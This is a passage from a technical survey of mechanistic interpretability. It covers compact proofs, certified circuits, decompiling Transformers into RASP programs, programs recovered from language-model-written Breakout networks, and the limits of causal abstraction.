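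The layer has 512 neurons, and each works mainly with one frequency $k$. Up to scaling, a neuron with phase $\phi_i$ computes $\max(0, \cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi_i))$ for inputs $a$ and $b$. It adds this to the score of each possible answer $c$ with the weight $\cos(kc+2\phi_i)$. The phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons is like adding up thin rectangles under a curve. The exact area is

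$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max\!\big(0, \cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi)\big)\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c)),$$

which is largest at the correct answer.

In the part of the sum that needs a bound, the slope of the curve is never more than 2, so at a distance $r$ from a neuron's phase, the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most $2r$. Adding up these limits over all the rectangles bounds the total error. This bound depends on the neurons' phases and widths but not on $a$, $b$ or $c$, so one pass over the neurons is enough to bound the error for every input.

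In the main network, the bound on the relative error was 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, while the true error was only 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues think the gap arises because they don't know how to account efficiently for neighbouring errors that cancel. They repeated the analysis on 151 networks and found that in 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output. Among those that also approximated the area closely, the median bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a bound that doesn't use the explanation. These percentages describe errors in the arithmetic inside one layer. An error of 40% in the scores could still change which answer scores highest, so the result does not guarantee the network's accuracy.

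In the area formula, the neurons' contribution includes the factor $|\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a-b))|$, so the scores should almost vanish for some pairs of numbers. The network's actual scores fit a formula without this factor better ($R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86). Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker second wave in most neurons, which the area formula omits. This wave has twice the main frequency and strengthens the correct answer where the main wave is weak.

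### Combining permutations

Wu and colleagues applied compact proofs to networks that combine two permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. There are 120 permutations and so 14,400 inputs. Two earlier studies had explained networks of this kind in different ways, and Wu and colleagues proposed an account that unifies them. Their proof has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network from the trained one's weights.
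2. Calculate the margin by which the correct answer beats every other answer in the idealised network.
3. Bound the difference between the trained network's scores and the idealised ones.
4. Count an input as correct if this difference is too small to overturn the margin.

The explanation shortens the second step. In the idealised network, the score of answer $z$ for inputs $x$ and $y$ depends only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, where $x^{-1}$ is the permutation that undoes $x$. This combination leaves everything in place exactly when $z$ is correct. The margin is therefore the same for all 14,400 inputs and only has to be calculated once.

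The resulting proof ran three times as fast as checking every input, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the trained networks. The researchers could not derive any useful bound from the earlier explanations alone. This is good evidence that the new explanation captures something the earlier ones missed, at least in the networks with high bounds. In the other networks, a low bound could mean that the network works differently or that the leftover errors were too large.

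### Circuits that provably agree with their network

Another line of work starts from circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that are supposed to produce some behaviour by themselves. To test a circuit, researchers patch all the other components, meaning they fix them at constant values such as zero or their average. They then check on sample inputs whether the output stays close to the original network's.

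Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace these samples with continuous regions. Let $f_G(x)$ be the network's output and $f_C(x \mid \alpha)$ the circuit's output when the omitted components have the values $\alpha$. A circuit is input-robust if, for fixed $\alpha$ and a tolerance $\delta$,

$$\lVert f_C(z \mid \alpha) - f_G(z)\rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z.$$

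Here $Z$ consists of a small region around each of several chosen inputs. A circuit is patching-robust if the same inequality holds at each chosen input for every value $\alpha$ that the omitted components can take when the network runs on some input in $Z$. Like causal scrubbing, this test replaces the values of supposedly irrelevant parts with values from other runs, but it covers infinitely many such values.

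A neural network verifier can prove such statements, but only indirectly. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, explain that verifiers usually check whether every input that meets one condition gives an output that meets another. Queries in the standard language can refer to only one network at a time, and not to its hidden neurons. For input robustness, Hadad and colleagues therefore join the original network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, as in the earlier method for comparing two networks. For patching robustness, the two halves receive different inputs, and the original network's activations fill in the parts that the circuit lacks.

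The search for a circuit begins with the whole network and goes through its components one by one. It removes a component if the verifier can certify that the circuit still meets the condition. Hadad and colleagues compared this with an ordinary search that tests the same condition only on samples. They used the verifier α,β-CROWN and image networks of the kind used in an annual verification competition. For handwritten digits (MNIST), the components were single neurons. For small photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and TaxiNet, a real-world image dataset, they were convolutional filters, each of which looks for one pattern across the image. The results for input robustness, averaged over 100 circuits per dataset, were:

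| Dataset | Ordinary search: size | Robust | Time | Certified search: size | Robust | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 100% | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 100% | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 100% | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 100% | 180 s |

The 100% follows from the method, which never removes a component without a certificate, so it is less informative than the comparison with ordinary circuits. Certified circuits needed only one to three more components on average, while most ordinary circuits failed on some input close to the images used to find them. The results for patching were similar. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or average values were robust, and the certified circuits were about the same size, but finding a certified circuit for CIFAR-10 took an hour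 and a half.

### Four meanings of "smallest circuit"

A circuit that contains the whole network always agrees with it, so the guarantee is only interesting if the circuit is small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four standards of minimality. Their example combines the values of six components by exclusive or: $v_1 = x_2$, $v_2 = v_3 = x_1$, $v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2$, and $v_6 = 0$. Duplicates cancel, so the output is $x_2$.

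| Standard | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one component breaks the circuit. | $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it. | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it. | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components. | $v_1$ |

The circuit $v_1, v_2, v_3$ looks minimal if one removes components singly, but $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel and can go together.

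For a network with $n$ components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes on the order of $\log n$ checks, and finding a locally minimal one takes on the order of $n^2$. If adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, a single pass of $n$ checks gives a subset-minimal circuit. The exclusive-or example lacks this property, since $v_1$ works alone but fails when $v_2$ is added. Hadad and colleagues prove that the property holds if one requires both kinds of robustness, the patching region includes the input region, and any mixture of activations from two runs is reachable. The last assumption is strong, and Network B violates it because mixing the coordinates of two of its states can give the unreachable point (0, 0).

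Under the same property, one can look for the smallest circuit by finding sets of components that every working circuit needs at least one member of. Suppose a circuit works if it contains $p$ and either $q$ or $r$. Then the sets are $\{p\}$ and $\{q, r\}$, and the smallest selections that include a member of each are $\{p, q\}$ and $\{p, r\}$. Finding such a selection is the minimum hitting set problem, which is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. In their experiments, Hadad and colleagues collected only sets of up to three components. This gives a lower limit on the size of the smallest circuit, and some of the circuits they found were exactly that size.

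There can be more than one smallest circuit, as $\{p, q\}$ and $\{p, r\}$ show. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, say they know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a Transformer used in practice.

### The distance from these theorems to refinement

An accuracy bound can be read as a statement about how often a network agrees with a reference program. For the network that finds the largest number, the program is `return max(a, b, c, d)`, and the best of the shorter proofs guarantees agreement on about 95% of sequences. Refinement requires agreement on all of them, so this proof establishes refinement only if the claim is restricted to the sequences it certifies. Even then, the theorem concerns only outputs. The account of the attention head shortens the proof but does not appear in the conclusion, and running the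 network on every sequence would establish a stronger result without it.

Provable circuit discovery shows that certain components inside a network are enough to approximate its output, but those components form a smaller network, not a human-readable program. A circuit of nineteen filters has no named variables or steps, so someone would still have to propose a program for it and prove that the two match. The tolerances of the two results would add up, and the combined guarantee would hold only near the chosen images.

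To explain a network's internal computation, a refinement proof would need to define an abstraction map and show that, under this map, every step of the network matches a step of the program. None of these studies attempts such a proof. Their tools might help, because a verifier that can compare a network with a circuit could also compare the network with a program if someone can write the program's steps as network layers.

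### Cost and size

There are $v$ possible numbers, sequences have length $k$, and activations have width $d$. Running every sequence takes on the order of $v^{k+1}kd$ operations. Checking simpler sequences takes $v^3k^2$, and the shorter proofs take about $v^2k^2 + v^2d$. Using the explanation removes $k$ from the exponent, so the method still works for twenty numbers.

A neuron that outputs $\max(0, x)$ is either active or inactive, so a verifier may have to consider up to $2^n$ combinations for a network with $n$ such neurons. Exact verification is possible for these networks, but verifiers often use looser bounds to save time. They may then fail to certify that a component can be removed safely even when it can, which leaves the circuit larger than necessary.

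The networks are tiny by current standards. The Transformer for four numbers has about 8,300 parameters, and the largest one that Gross and colleagues tested has about 12,600. The networks for modular addition have roughly 200,000, but the bound covers only their layer of neurons. Hadad and colleagues applied their method to image networks with several layers, including a ResNet, a common design for image recognition, but acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models. Gross and colleagues consider it an open question whether their method can scale, and expect the answer to depend on whether researchers can explain larger networks faithfully.

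Their proofs also treat weights and activations as real numbers, but computers round them. Gross and colleagues left this gap for later work, and Cordeiro and colleagues describe the same problem in network verification generally. For a single pass through a small network, the rounding errors are probably negligible. A policy with memory feeds its rounded state into the next step, so a proof about it would have to control both the rounding errors and the unexplained ones over the whole run.

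## Translating a network's weights into a program

Proving that a program describes a network's interior requires a program and a map between its states and the network's. In the methods described so far, a person proposes the program or an algorithm builds it from recorded behaviour. Transformers allow a more direct approach, because algebra can turn their weights into a program. Under one assumption, that program computes exactly what the network computes. It is usually far too long to read, so the hard part is shortening it without losing the connection to the network.

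### A language with a Transformer's operations

RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) is a programming language from 2021 whose operations mirror those of a Transformer. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, define a dialect called D-RASP, for "Decompiled RASP", and translate trained networks into it. Every program starts with two variables. At each place in a text, `token` records which symbol stands there and `pos` records which position it is. Both are lists with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The language has four main operations:

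- `select` gives a score to each pair of positions, which determines how much the later position draws on the earlier one.
- `aggregate` uses these scores to take a weighted average of a variable over all positions so far.
- `element_wise_op` applies a function to the variables at a single position.
- `project` turns a variable into scores for the possible next symbols.

The first two operations together correspond to an attention head, the third to a layer of neurons, and the fourth to the network's output layer.

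### The exact translation

The network itself does not keep symbol and position apart. One matrix, $E$, turns the symbol into a list of activations, another, $P$, does the same for the position, and the network adds the two lists. If $t_i$ and $p_i$ stand for `token` and `pos` at position $i$, the activations there are $Et_i + Pp_i$. To decide how much position $i$ should draw on position $s$, an attention head combines the activations at both through a matrix of weights $M$. Multiplying this out gives four terms:

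$$(Et_i + Pp_i)^\top M\,(Et_s + Pp_s) = t_i^\top (E^\top M E)\, t_s + t_i^\top (E^\top M P)\, p_s + p_i^\top (P^\top M E)\, t_s + p_i^\top (P^\top M P)\, p_s.$$

Each term becomes one `select` line. The matrix $E^\top M E$ has a row and a column for every symbol, and each entry shows how strongly one symbol attends to another. The matrix $P^\top M P$ does the same for positions, and might show that every position attends to the one before it. A person can read these matrices because their rows and columns correspond to symbols or positions, unlike those of $M$. Their size depends on the number of symbols and positions, not on the number of activations in the network.

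The head then takes a weighted average of activations. Since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, the program can average `token` and `pos` separately. Later layers work the same way, with more variables. A layer of neurons doesn't split up like this, so it becomes an `element_wise_op` that takes all the existing variables as inputs.

One operation, layer normalisation, gets in the way. At several points the network subtracts the mean from the activations at a position and divides them by their standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on all the contributions together, so no fixed matrix can describe what happens to any one of them. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace the divisor:

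$$\frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta \quad\Rightarrow\quad (x - \bar{x})\,\gamma' + \beta.$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the activations, $\sigma^2(x)$ is their variance, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the other Greek letters are parameters. If the two sides are exactly equal for a network built like the language model GPT-2, some D-RASP program gives the same output as the network on every input the network accepts.

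The theorem also covers the network's interior, where fixed matrices recover the activations at every layer from the program's variables. These matrices form a linear concretisation map, and pairing each program state with the network state it maps to gives a bisimulation. There may be no map in the other direction, because the network adds together contributions that the program stores separately, so two program states can correspond to the same network state.

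### Sixteen million lines

Each attention head makes a new average of each existing variable, so four heads multiply the number of variables by five at each layer. If the layer of neurons is also split into functions of one variable each, the number then doubles. The number of `select` lines grows even faster, because each head needs one for every pair of variables.

| Layer | Variables before | Lines for attention | Variables after |
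|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,680 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 160,800 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,008,000 | 20,000 |

A one-layer network with four heads becomes a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network becomes one of 16,201,616 lines. Both counts include the lines for neurons and outputs. The longer program corresponds exactly to its network, but nobody could understand the network by reading it.

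Huang and colleagues shorten the program by cutting connections. For each connection, they train a gate, which gives the probability of keeping it, and a constant that replaces it if they cut it. Training balances staying close to the original network's output probabilities against keeping few connections. Changing the emphasis on keeping few connections produces programs of different lengths.

The method first cuts connections between whole components, each of which stands for many lines, so it never writes out all 16 million lines. It then expands what is left into separate paths and cuts again, and finally does the same for the pairs of variables in the `select` lines. During this process, it also tries to replace each layer of neurons with several single-variable functions, refitted to reproduce the original outputs.

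The last step replaces a matrix or function with a simple named operation from a library when this causes little loss. The library includes "attend to the same symbol", "attend to the previous position" and "keep only the largest entry". Such replacements worked for 34% of the `select` operations in the published programs, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the functions that replace neurons. A person has to interpret the rest from heat maps and sample inputs.

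For the task of finding the most frequent letter in a text, both the 56-line program and the 16-million-line program shrank to three lines. The first line averages `token` over the text to get each letter's share, the second uses these shares as scores, and the third turns the scores into a prediction.

### A program that checks brackets

A slightly longer example comes from a network that reads strings of brackets nested at most four deep. After each symbol, the network has to indicate which symbols may come next: an opening bracket, a closing bracket or the end of the string. The recovered program, with clearer names, is:

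`share := average of token over all positions so far`
`score := f(share)`
`allowed := every symbol with a positive score`

The variable `share` holds the proportions of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers. Proportions alone wouldn't reveal the depth, because one unclosed bracket changes them a lot in a short string and very little in a long one. But every string contains exactly one start marker, so its share shows how long the string is. Dividing by it turns proportions back into counts:

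$$\text{depth} = \frac{\text{share of opening} - \text{share of closing}}{\text{share of start markers}}.$$

| String so far | Start | Opening | Closing | Depth | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | opening, end |
| `(()` | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1 | opening, closing |
| `((((` | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 4 | closing |
| `()` | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | opening, end |

The function `f` is still a learned layer of neurons because the library had no replacement for it. Huang and colleagues worked out its rule by looking at sample inputs. The rule allows an opening bracket if the depth is below 4, a closing bracket if the depth is above 0, and the end of the string if the depth is 0. The program agreed with the network on 99% of test strings.

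Most programmers would solve this task with a variable `depth` that goes up by one at each opening bracket and down by one at each closing bracket. The equation above is an abstraction map from the recovered program to that counter, using only a subtraction and a division. Like network C with its list of presses, however, the network goes back over the whole string at every position instead of updating a counter.

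After ten brackets, one level of depth changes the difference between the shares by 1/11, but after 150 brackets it changes it by only 1/151, so `f` has to distinguish values that get closer together as the string gets longer. This may be why the network was always right on strings of up to 100 symbols but right on only 98.3% of those with 101 to 150.

### Which networks yielded a program

Huang and colleagues trained small Transformers on 28 tasks with inputs of up to 50 symbols, then tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a decompilation as successful if a program matched the network on at least 90% of inputs. The results for the best network on each task were:

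| Type of task | Tasks | Network also works on long inputs | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 17 | 14 | 9 |

None of the six networks that failed on long inputs yielded a program. One of them had trained on parity, the lamp's task, and was right on 93.9% of inputs of the training lengths but only 63.2% of the longest ones. A related task, recognizing strings that consist of an even number of *a*'s, did yield a program. This task is like the lamp's task with a press at every step, so the position alone determines whether the count is even. The recovered program looks up where the string started and compares that with the current position.

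The researchers had expected this pattern because of an existing conjecture that Transformers handle longer inputs than they trained on when a short RASP program solves the task. They therefore infer that a network that fails to decompile probably relies on shortcuts that no short program describes.

That reading fits the parity network well, but not all the failures. Five networks for formal languages worked on long inputs but yielded no program, because their behaviour changed too much when a constant replaced the divisor in layer normalisation. One of them checked brackets nested up to three deep, although networks for depths of two, four and twelve all yielded programs. It seems unlikely that only depth three lacks a short program, and Huang and colleagues accept that replacing the divisor can cause the method to miss one. For another of the five languages, failure was expected, because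 earlier theoretical work had shown that C-RASP, a closely related programming language, cannot express it.

A separate experiment tested whether long inputs alone explained the failures. Six networks were nearly perfect at the training lengths and poor on the longest inputs. When the researchers required a match only on inputs of up to 50 symbols, three of the six could be decompiled. The other three still could not, so a network can solve a task on short inputs in a way that the method cannot simplify even for those inputs.

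Retraining with ten random seeds showed how much the programs depend on chance. On the most-frequent-letter task, the ten networks had seven different sets of remaining connections but all yielded the same program. This supports the idea that the program reflects something about the computation beyond its location in the network. Yielding a program was less closely linked to success on long inputs in this experiment. On a task with three interleaved sequences, two of the ten networks yielded programs, but none of the ten passed the test on long inputs.

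The program extracted from another network changed during training. The network had to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols occurs twice. After 3,300 steps, the program made two comparisons, one for the current symbol and one for the symbol before it, and added the results. By the end of training, it combined three neighbouring symbols into one variable and then compared these combinations. Both versions of the network copied more than 99% of long strings correctly, so testing their outputs would hardly have distinguished them.

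### What the 90% threshold gives up

The exact translation gives the same output scores as the network on every input. The shortened program only needs to choose the same symbols on 90% of a random sample. This test is strict in that a string matches only if the program agrees with the network at every position that counts. A string with 99 matching predictions out of 100 fails, so agreement per prediction can be well above 90%. But the test is lenient about the output scores, because it ignores their size. For the algorithmic tasks it compares only the highest-scoring symbol, and for the formal languages only which symbols are allowed next. A program could be much less certain than the network and still reach 100% agreement.

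Huang and colleagues say they chose the threshold by common sense, and they did not apply it strictly to the final step. For the task with three interleaved sequences, one program matched the network on 92% of inputs before the library's operations replaced some of its matrices, and on 80% afterwards. For a program that counts from one number to another, the match fell from 94% to 86%. In both cases, the more readable program describes the network less accurately. For each task, a different network yielded a final program above the threshold, which matched on 97% of inputs for the interleaved sequences and 92% for counting.

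Shortening the program also loses the exact relation between its inner states and the network's. In the full translation, fixed matrices turn the program's variables into the network's activations. Shortening replaces some of those variables with learned constants and refits some of the functions. Training adjusts both to reproduce the network's outputs, so some of the program's agreement with the network may come from that training. The discrete game-playing policies that Koul and colleagues extracted raise the same problem, because they had also received some training.

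The shortened program is still more than an imitation of the network, because each remaining line comes from particular weights. A researcher can therefore form a specific hypothesis about where in the network each variable is represented. The match score compares only outputs, so testing that hypothesis would require interchange interventions or the component conditions that Palumbo and colleagues proposed.

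### Networks with a known program

It is hard to check whether a method has extracted the right program from an ordinary trained network, because the right program isn't known. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and others published in 2023, avoids this problem by turning a known RASP program into the weights of a Transformer. Each operation in the program becomes a particular component, so researchers know exactly what a method should find. Several researchers have since recovered RASP programs from Tracr's networks. This doesn't show that ordinary training produces anything similar, so Huang and colleagues worked with normally trained networks.

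Compiled weights also look unlike trained ones. Interchange intervention training narrows the gap by training a new network to have the internal structure of a chosen program. It swaps parts of the network's state between runs, as in the tests described earlier, and adjusts the weights until the output changes as it would in the program. A strict version also requires that swapping any part without a role in the program leaves the output unchanged. InterpBench is a collection of networks made this way, many from Tracr's programs. Tan and colleagues describe these networks' weights as closer to those of conventionally trained networks.

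Tan and colleagues used such networks, whose circuits are known, to test methods for finding circuits. Each method scores every connection. The usual measure of accuracy is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen connection in the circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen connection outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On 16 networks not used for training or selection, their own method, which learns from the circuits of other networks, had a median AUROC of 0.946. A second method, adapted from research on graphs, reached 0.950.

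These scores are high, but a circuit is usually a small part of a network. Suppose 20 of 1,000 connections belong to the circuit. With an AUROC of 0.95, the average circuit connection ranks below about 49 of the other 980, so a researcher who kept the 20 highest-scoring connections could include many wrong ones. The scores also varied between networks, with the middle half running from 0.841 to 0.980 for the first method.

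When a network has a clear correct answer, the methods recover much of it, but only as a set of connections. A person must still work out what those connections compute. The test conditions are also favourable, because these networks were trained to respond to swaps exactly as a program predicts. A network trained without that constraint may store a variable in several places or have no part that corresponds to it. Test networks with known answers are also difficult to produce. When Tan and colleagues tried to add networks for 30 further programs, only eight passed their check.

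### A Breakout network written as numbers

Language models are another recent source of networks with a known design. In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of a small working network in a single reply, without running any code. They called this weight-space programming. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiments in a three-day sprint and added a test in the opposite direction, from weights back to a program.

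The network in the main example plays a miniature version of Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. It reads a 10×10 grid with six kinds of objects, chooses one of six actions, and has two layers of 32 neurons and 20,486 weights. The MIT network scored 517, and three new attempts scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra was probably not reproducing a network it had seen, because it did equally well on mirrored and upside-down versions of the game made up for the experiment. A network written for the standard game scored almost nothing on either version.

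Astra set all but 815 of the weights to zero, and only six of the 32 neurons in the first layer do anything. Many of the weights are huge, up to 1,000, so the neurons they feed act as switches. By contrast, a network of the same shape trained on the game with reinforcement learning has almost no zeros, a median weight of 0.08 and no weight above 9.

Goworek and colleagues gave the weights to two language models, Astra itself and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and asked each for an equivalent Python program. Both models also received the game's rules and source code. They could use Python to analyse the weights but were not allowed to run the network or simulate the game. They finished in about four and six minutes. Each program chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and the programs and the network had the same average score over 1,000 games, 502.9.

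The two models also described the network's internals in the same way. Two neurons track the direction of the ball, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Nothing in the network responds to the bricks. This account matches the design Astra described when it wrote the weights, so the recovered program can be compared with a record of the intended one, which is unusual. Both models could reproduce the network's outputs even when they knew nothing about the game.

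A perfect result on 49,189 states is not a proof, since even if the states were independent random draws from play, the calculation used earlier for perfect samples would allow an error rate of up to 0.006%. States from the same game resemble each other, so the uncertainty is probably larger. A proof seems feasible for a network with so few active parts, and Gross has applied model checking to other networks that language models wrote.

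### Exact only on possible boards

The researchers repeated this with Breakout networks written by three other language models. Each program again matched its network in every game state tested, including those where the network played badly. One of these networks scored 1 point on average, and its program made the same mistakes, which a program designed only to play Breakout well would not have done.

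A network can also be given boards that cannot occur in play, such as one with two balls. The Python programs match Astra's network even on these boards, because its decision neurons have weights between 200 and 1,000 and so switch fully on or off for any input. The corresponding weights in the network by Claude Opus 5.5 are 3 and −3, so its neurons can be partly on for impossible boards, and simple rules then don't describe them exactly.

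This doesn't matter for proving how the second network plays, since the relation holds on reachable states. It would matter in an intervention test, because the Python rules might predict incorrectly after a swap between two games, even though they describe ordinary play perfectly.

### From written networks to trained ones

Goworek and colleagues decompiled only networks that language models had written, so their result does not show that the same approach works on a trained network. They interpret the written networks as compiled programs, and the order in which models gained the relevant abilities supports this. Models released in July 2026 could write Python programs that played well but not networks that did. Claude Opus 5's program, for example, scored 580 at Breakout, while its network scored 31. Models could turn a strategy into weights only a generation later.

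The written networks did badly at recognising handwritten digits, a task with no obvious program. Astra's networks were right on 49.6% of images on average, while comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82.0%, and training a network of the same shape gives 96.7%. Astra could not write down what the trained network computes as a set of rules, and whether a short program for it exists is an open question.

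The working note also reports a test of how well language models can read trained networks, in which the models wrote descriptions rather than programs. Astra named the right game for all four networks from the original study, three times each. Much of this information is visible in the first layer, where the sizes of the weights form a map of where each kind of object appears. With new games, Astra usually recovered the map but missed the rules. For a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes but wrote that the player collects a mole by stepping on it. The player must also choose the action that otherwise does nothing while standing on the mole. A program for the policy would have to include this kind of detail.

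The note lists other weaknesses. Most results come from one to five runs. Models from the same families that the study evaluates wrote most of its code, and nobody has independently reviewed that code. In the decompilation test, only an instruction kept the two models from running the network, although another AI agent later checked that they had obeyed it.

### Planning inside the Sokoban policy

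The Sokoban policy described at the start is a harder case, because it learned by itself and its task requires planning. D-RASP does not apply to it because it is not a Transformer. MIPS, which produced Python programs for small recurrent networks, works only if the hidden states form finitely many clusters, and the policy's hidden state of 19,200 changing numbers is unlikely to do so.

In their 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues analysed the network by hand. Besides the channels that hold planned paths, they describe filters, the "plan extension kernels" of their title, that make these paths longer. This suggests a program whose main loop looks roughly like this:

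`plan := extend(plan, board)`
`action := next move towards carrying out plan`

Establishing a simulation would first require a function that reads `plan` from the network's memory. The path channels provide much of `plan`. But erasing the other channels also lowered the solve rate somewhat, so a program whose only memory is the planned paths probably leaves something out.

The second requirement is an exact rule for `extend`. The rule must specify how filters lengthen paths, what happens when two paths compete for the same square, and what happens when a path hits a wall and the network has to abandon it. One could then translate the network's memory into a plan, apply the rule, and compare the result with the plan read from the network one step later. If the two plans matched for every reachable memory and board, and the actions matched too, the relation would be a simulation.

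The erasure experiments test a weaker claim, because a policy that used its path channels in some other way would also perform worse without them. Swapping between two workable plans, as suggested earlier, would test this program better.

Even a complete account would probably relate the network to the program only approximately. The values in a path channel vary continuously, while a list of planned moves either contains a move or does not. Any function from channel values to planned moves therefore needs a cutoff, and near that cutoff a small change in the network's memory could change the program's plan without changing what the policy does.

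## Why some relation can always be found

To relate the Sokoban policy to a planning program, a researcher has to choose a map from channel values to planned moves. With enough freedom in that choice, the researcher can make almost any program fit. A mild version of this problem came up with simulations, since pairing the states that share a history always works when a deterministic network and a deterministic program give equal outputs. Causal abstraction also requires the right response to interventions, but this requirement is nearly as easy to meet if nothing limits the map.

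### A stone that runs a program

Philosophers met the problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam gave an early answer: an object runs a program if some mapping from the object's states to the program's states makes the object's changes follow the program's steps. In 1988 Putnam argued that this condition is so weak that every ordinary object runs every program of a simple kind. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992, and Geiger and colleagues, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, mention a version by Ian Hinckfuss that predates both.

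A stone warming in the sun illustrates the argument. At noon its temperature is 20.0 degrees, and after one, two and three minutes it is 20.1, 20.2 and 20.3. Suppose somebody presses the lamp's button once a minute, so that *lamp* goes through the values 0, 1, 0, 1. If 20.0 and 20.2 stand for 0, and 20.1 and 20.3 stand for 1, the stone follows the lamp program exactly. States can be matched to values in this way for any run of limited length and any object that doesn't return to an earlier state.

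In 1996 David Chalmers replied that the object must also match the program in situations that did not arise. If nobody had pressed the button at 12:02, *lamp* would have stayed at 1, but the stone would still have warmed to 20.2 degrees, which stands for 0. The stone therefore does not run the program.

A simulation already meets this requirement because it covers every input. But network C also meets it, even though it stores only a list of all presses and nothing in that list acts as *lamp*. Chalmers's account is stricter. It treats a program's state as a list of components, each of which must correspond to its own part of the object, and the parts must affect each other as the components do. Constructive abstraction requires much the same of a network and tests it with interventions.

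### Five premises

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that even this demand is nearly empty when the alignment map can be any invertible change of a layer's coordinates. For any network and any program that meet five premises, some alignment map makes the program a causal abstraction of the network. The result covers interchange interventions, including those whose source run itself contains an intervention. The premises are:

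1. **Countable inputs.** One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends.
2. **Injective layers.** Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. **Surjective outputs.** In every layer, each possible output has at least one setting of the activations that makes the rest of the network give that output, without a tie.
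4. **Enough room.** Every program variable can have an activation of its own, in layers that respect the order of the program's steps, and every layer has at least one activation to spare.
5. **Equal outputs.** The network and the program agree on every ordinary input.

Network D violates the second premise because its first layer maps some different inputs to the same state. This made it possible to rule out a program that begins with *a* XOR *b*.

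### How the map does the program's work

A small network H shows how the construction works. It computes the exclusive or of two bits, and the program to be matched has one intermediate variable:

`v := a`
`out := v XOR b`

Network H has a hidden layer with two activations, $x$ and $y$. The first already contains the final answer, and the network outputs 1 if $x$ is greater than ½. The second retains a faint trace of the input, but the output doesn't depend on $y$.

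| Input number | *a* | *b* | Hidden state $(x, y)$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0.01) | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0.02) | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | (0, 0.03) | 0 |

The program seems to be a poor account of this layer, since the network has already combined the two bits. The following alignment map makes it fit anyway:

1. Give the hidden state for input $n$ the new coordinates $(n, n)$, so that either coordinate alone identifies the input. The first stands for *v*, which is 1 if the coordinate is 2 or 3. The second is the spare.
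2. Swapping the first coordinate from source $m$ into base $n$ gives $(m, n)$. If $m$ and $n$ differ, no ordinary input produces this pair, so the map is still free to turn it into any unused activations.
3. For each of the 12 such pairs, work out the output that the program predicts. Let the pair stand for the activations whose $x$ is that output and whose $y$ is $4m+n+1$, which no other pair uses.
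4. Extend the map to all other points in any way that keeps it invertible.

With input 0 as the base and input 2 as the source, the program changes *v* to 1, keeps *b* at 0 and predicts 1. The new coordinates are (2, 0), which stand for the activations (1, 9), and network H outputs 1. The output matches the prediction in all 16 swaps, so interchange-intervention accuracy is 100%. But step 3 computes the exclusive or of *v* and *b*, and network H only reads off the result.

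The general proof works the same way. Even with infinitely many inputs, a layer can reach only countably many states in runs on those inputs, while each coordinate can be any real number, so every coordinate can identify the state by itself. For the swapped states, by the third premise, at least one setting of the activations gives the predicted output. Since small changes in a network's activations change its output scores only slightly, all settings close to that one give the same output. Uncountably many settings are therefore available, and only countably many are in use. The proof then moves on to the next layer, where the spare coordinate preserves the values of earlier program variables.

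### How many programs fit

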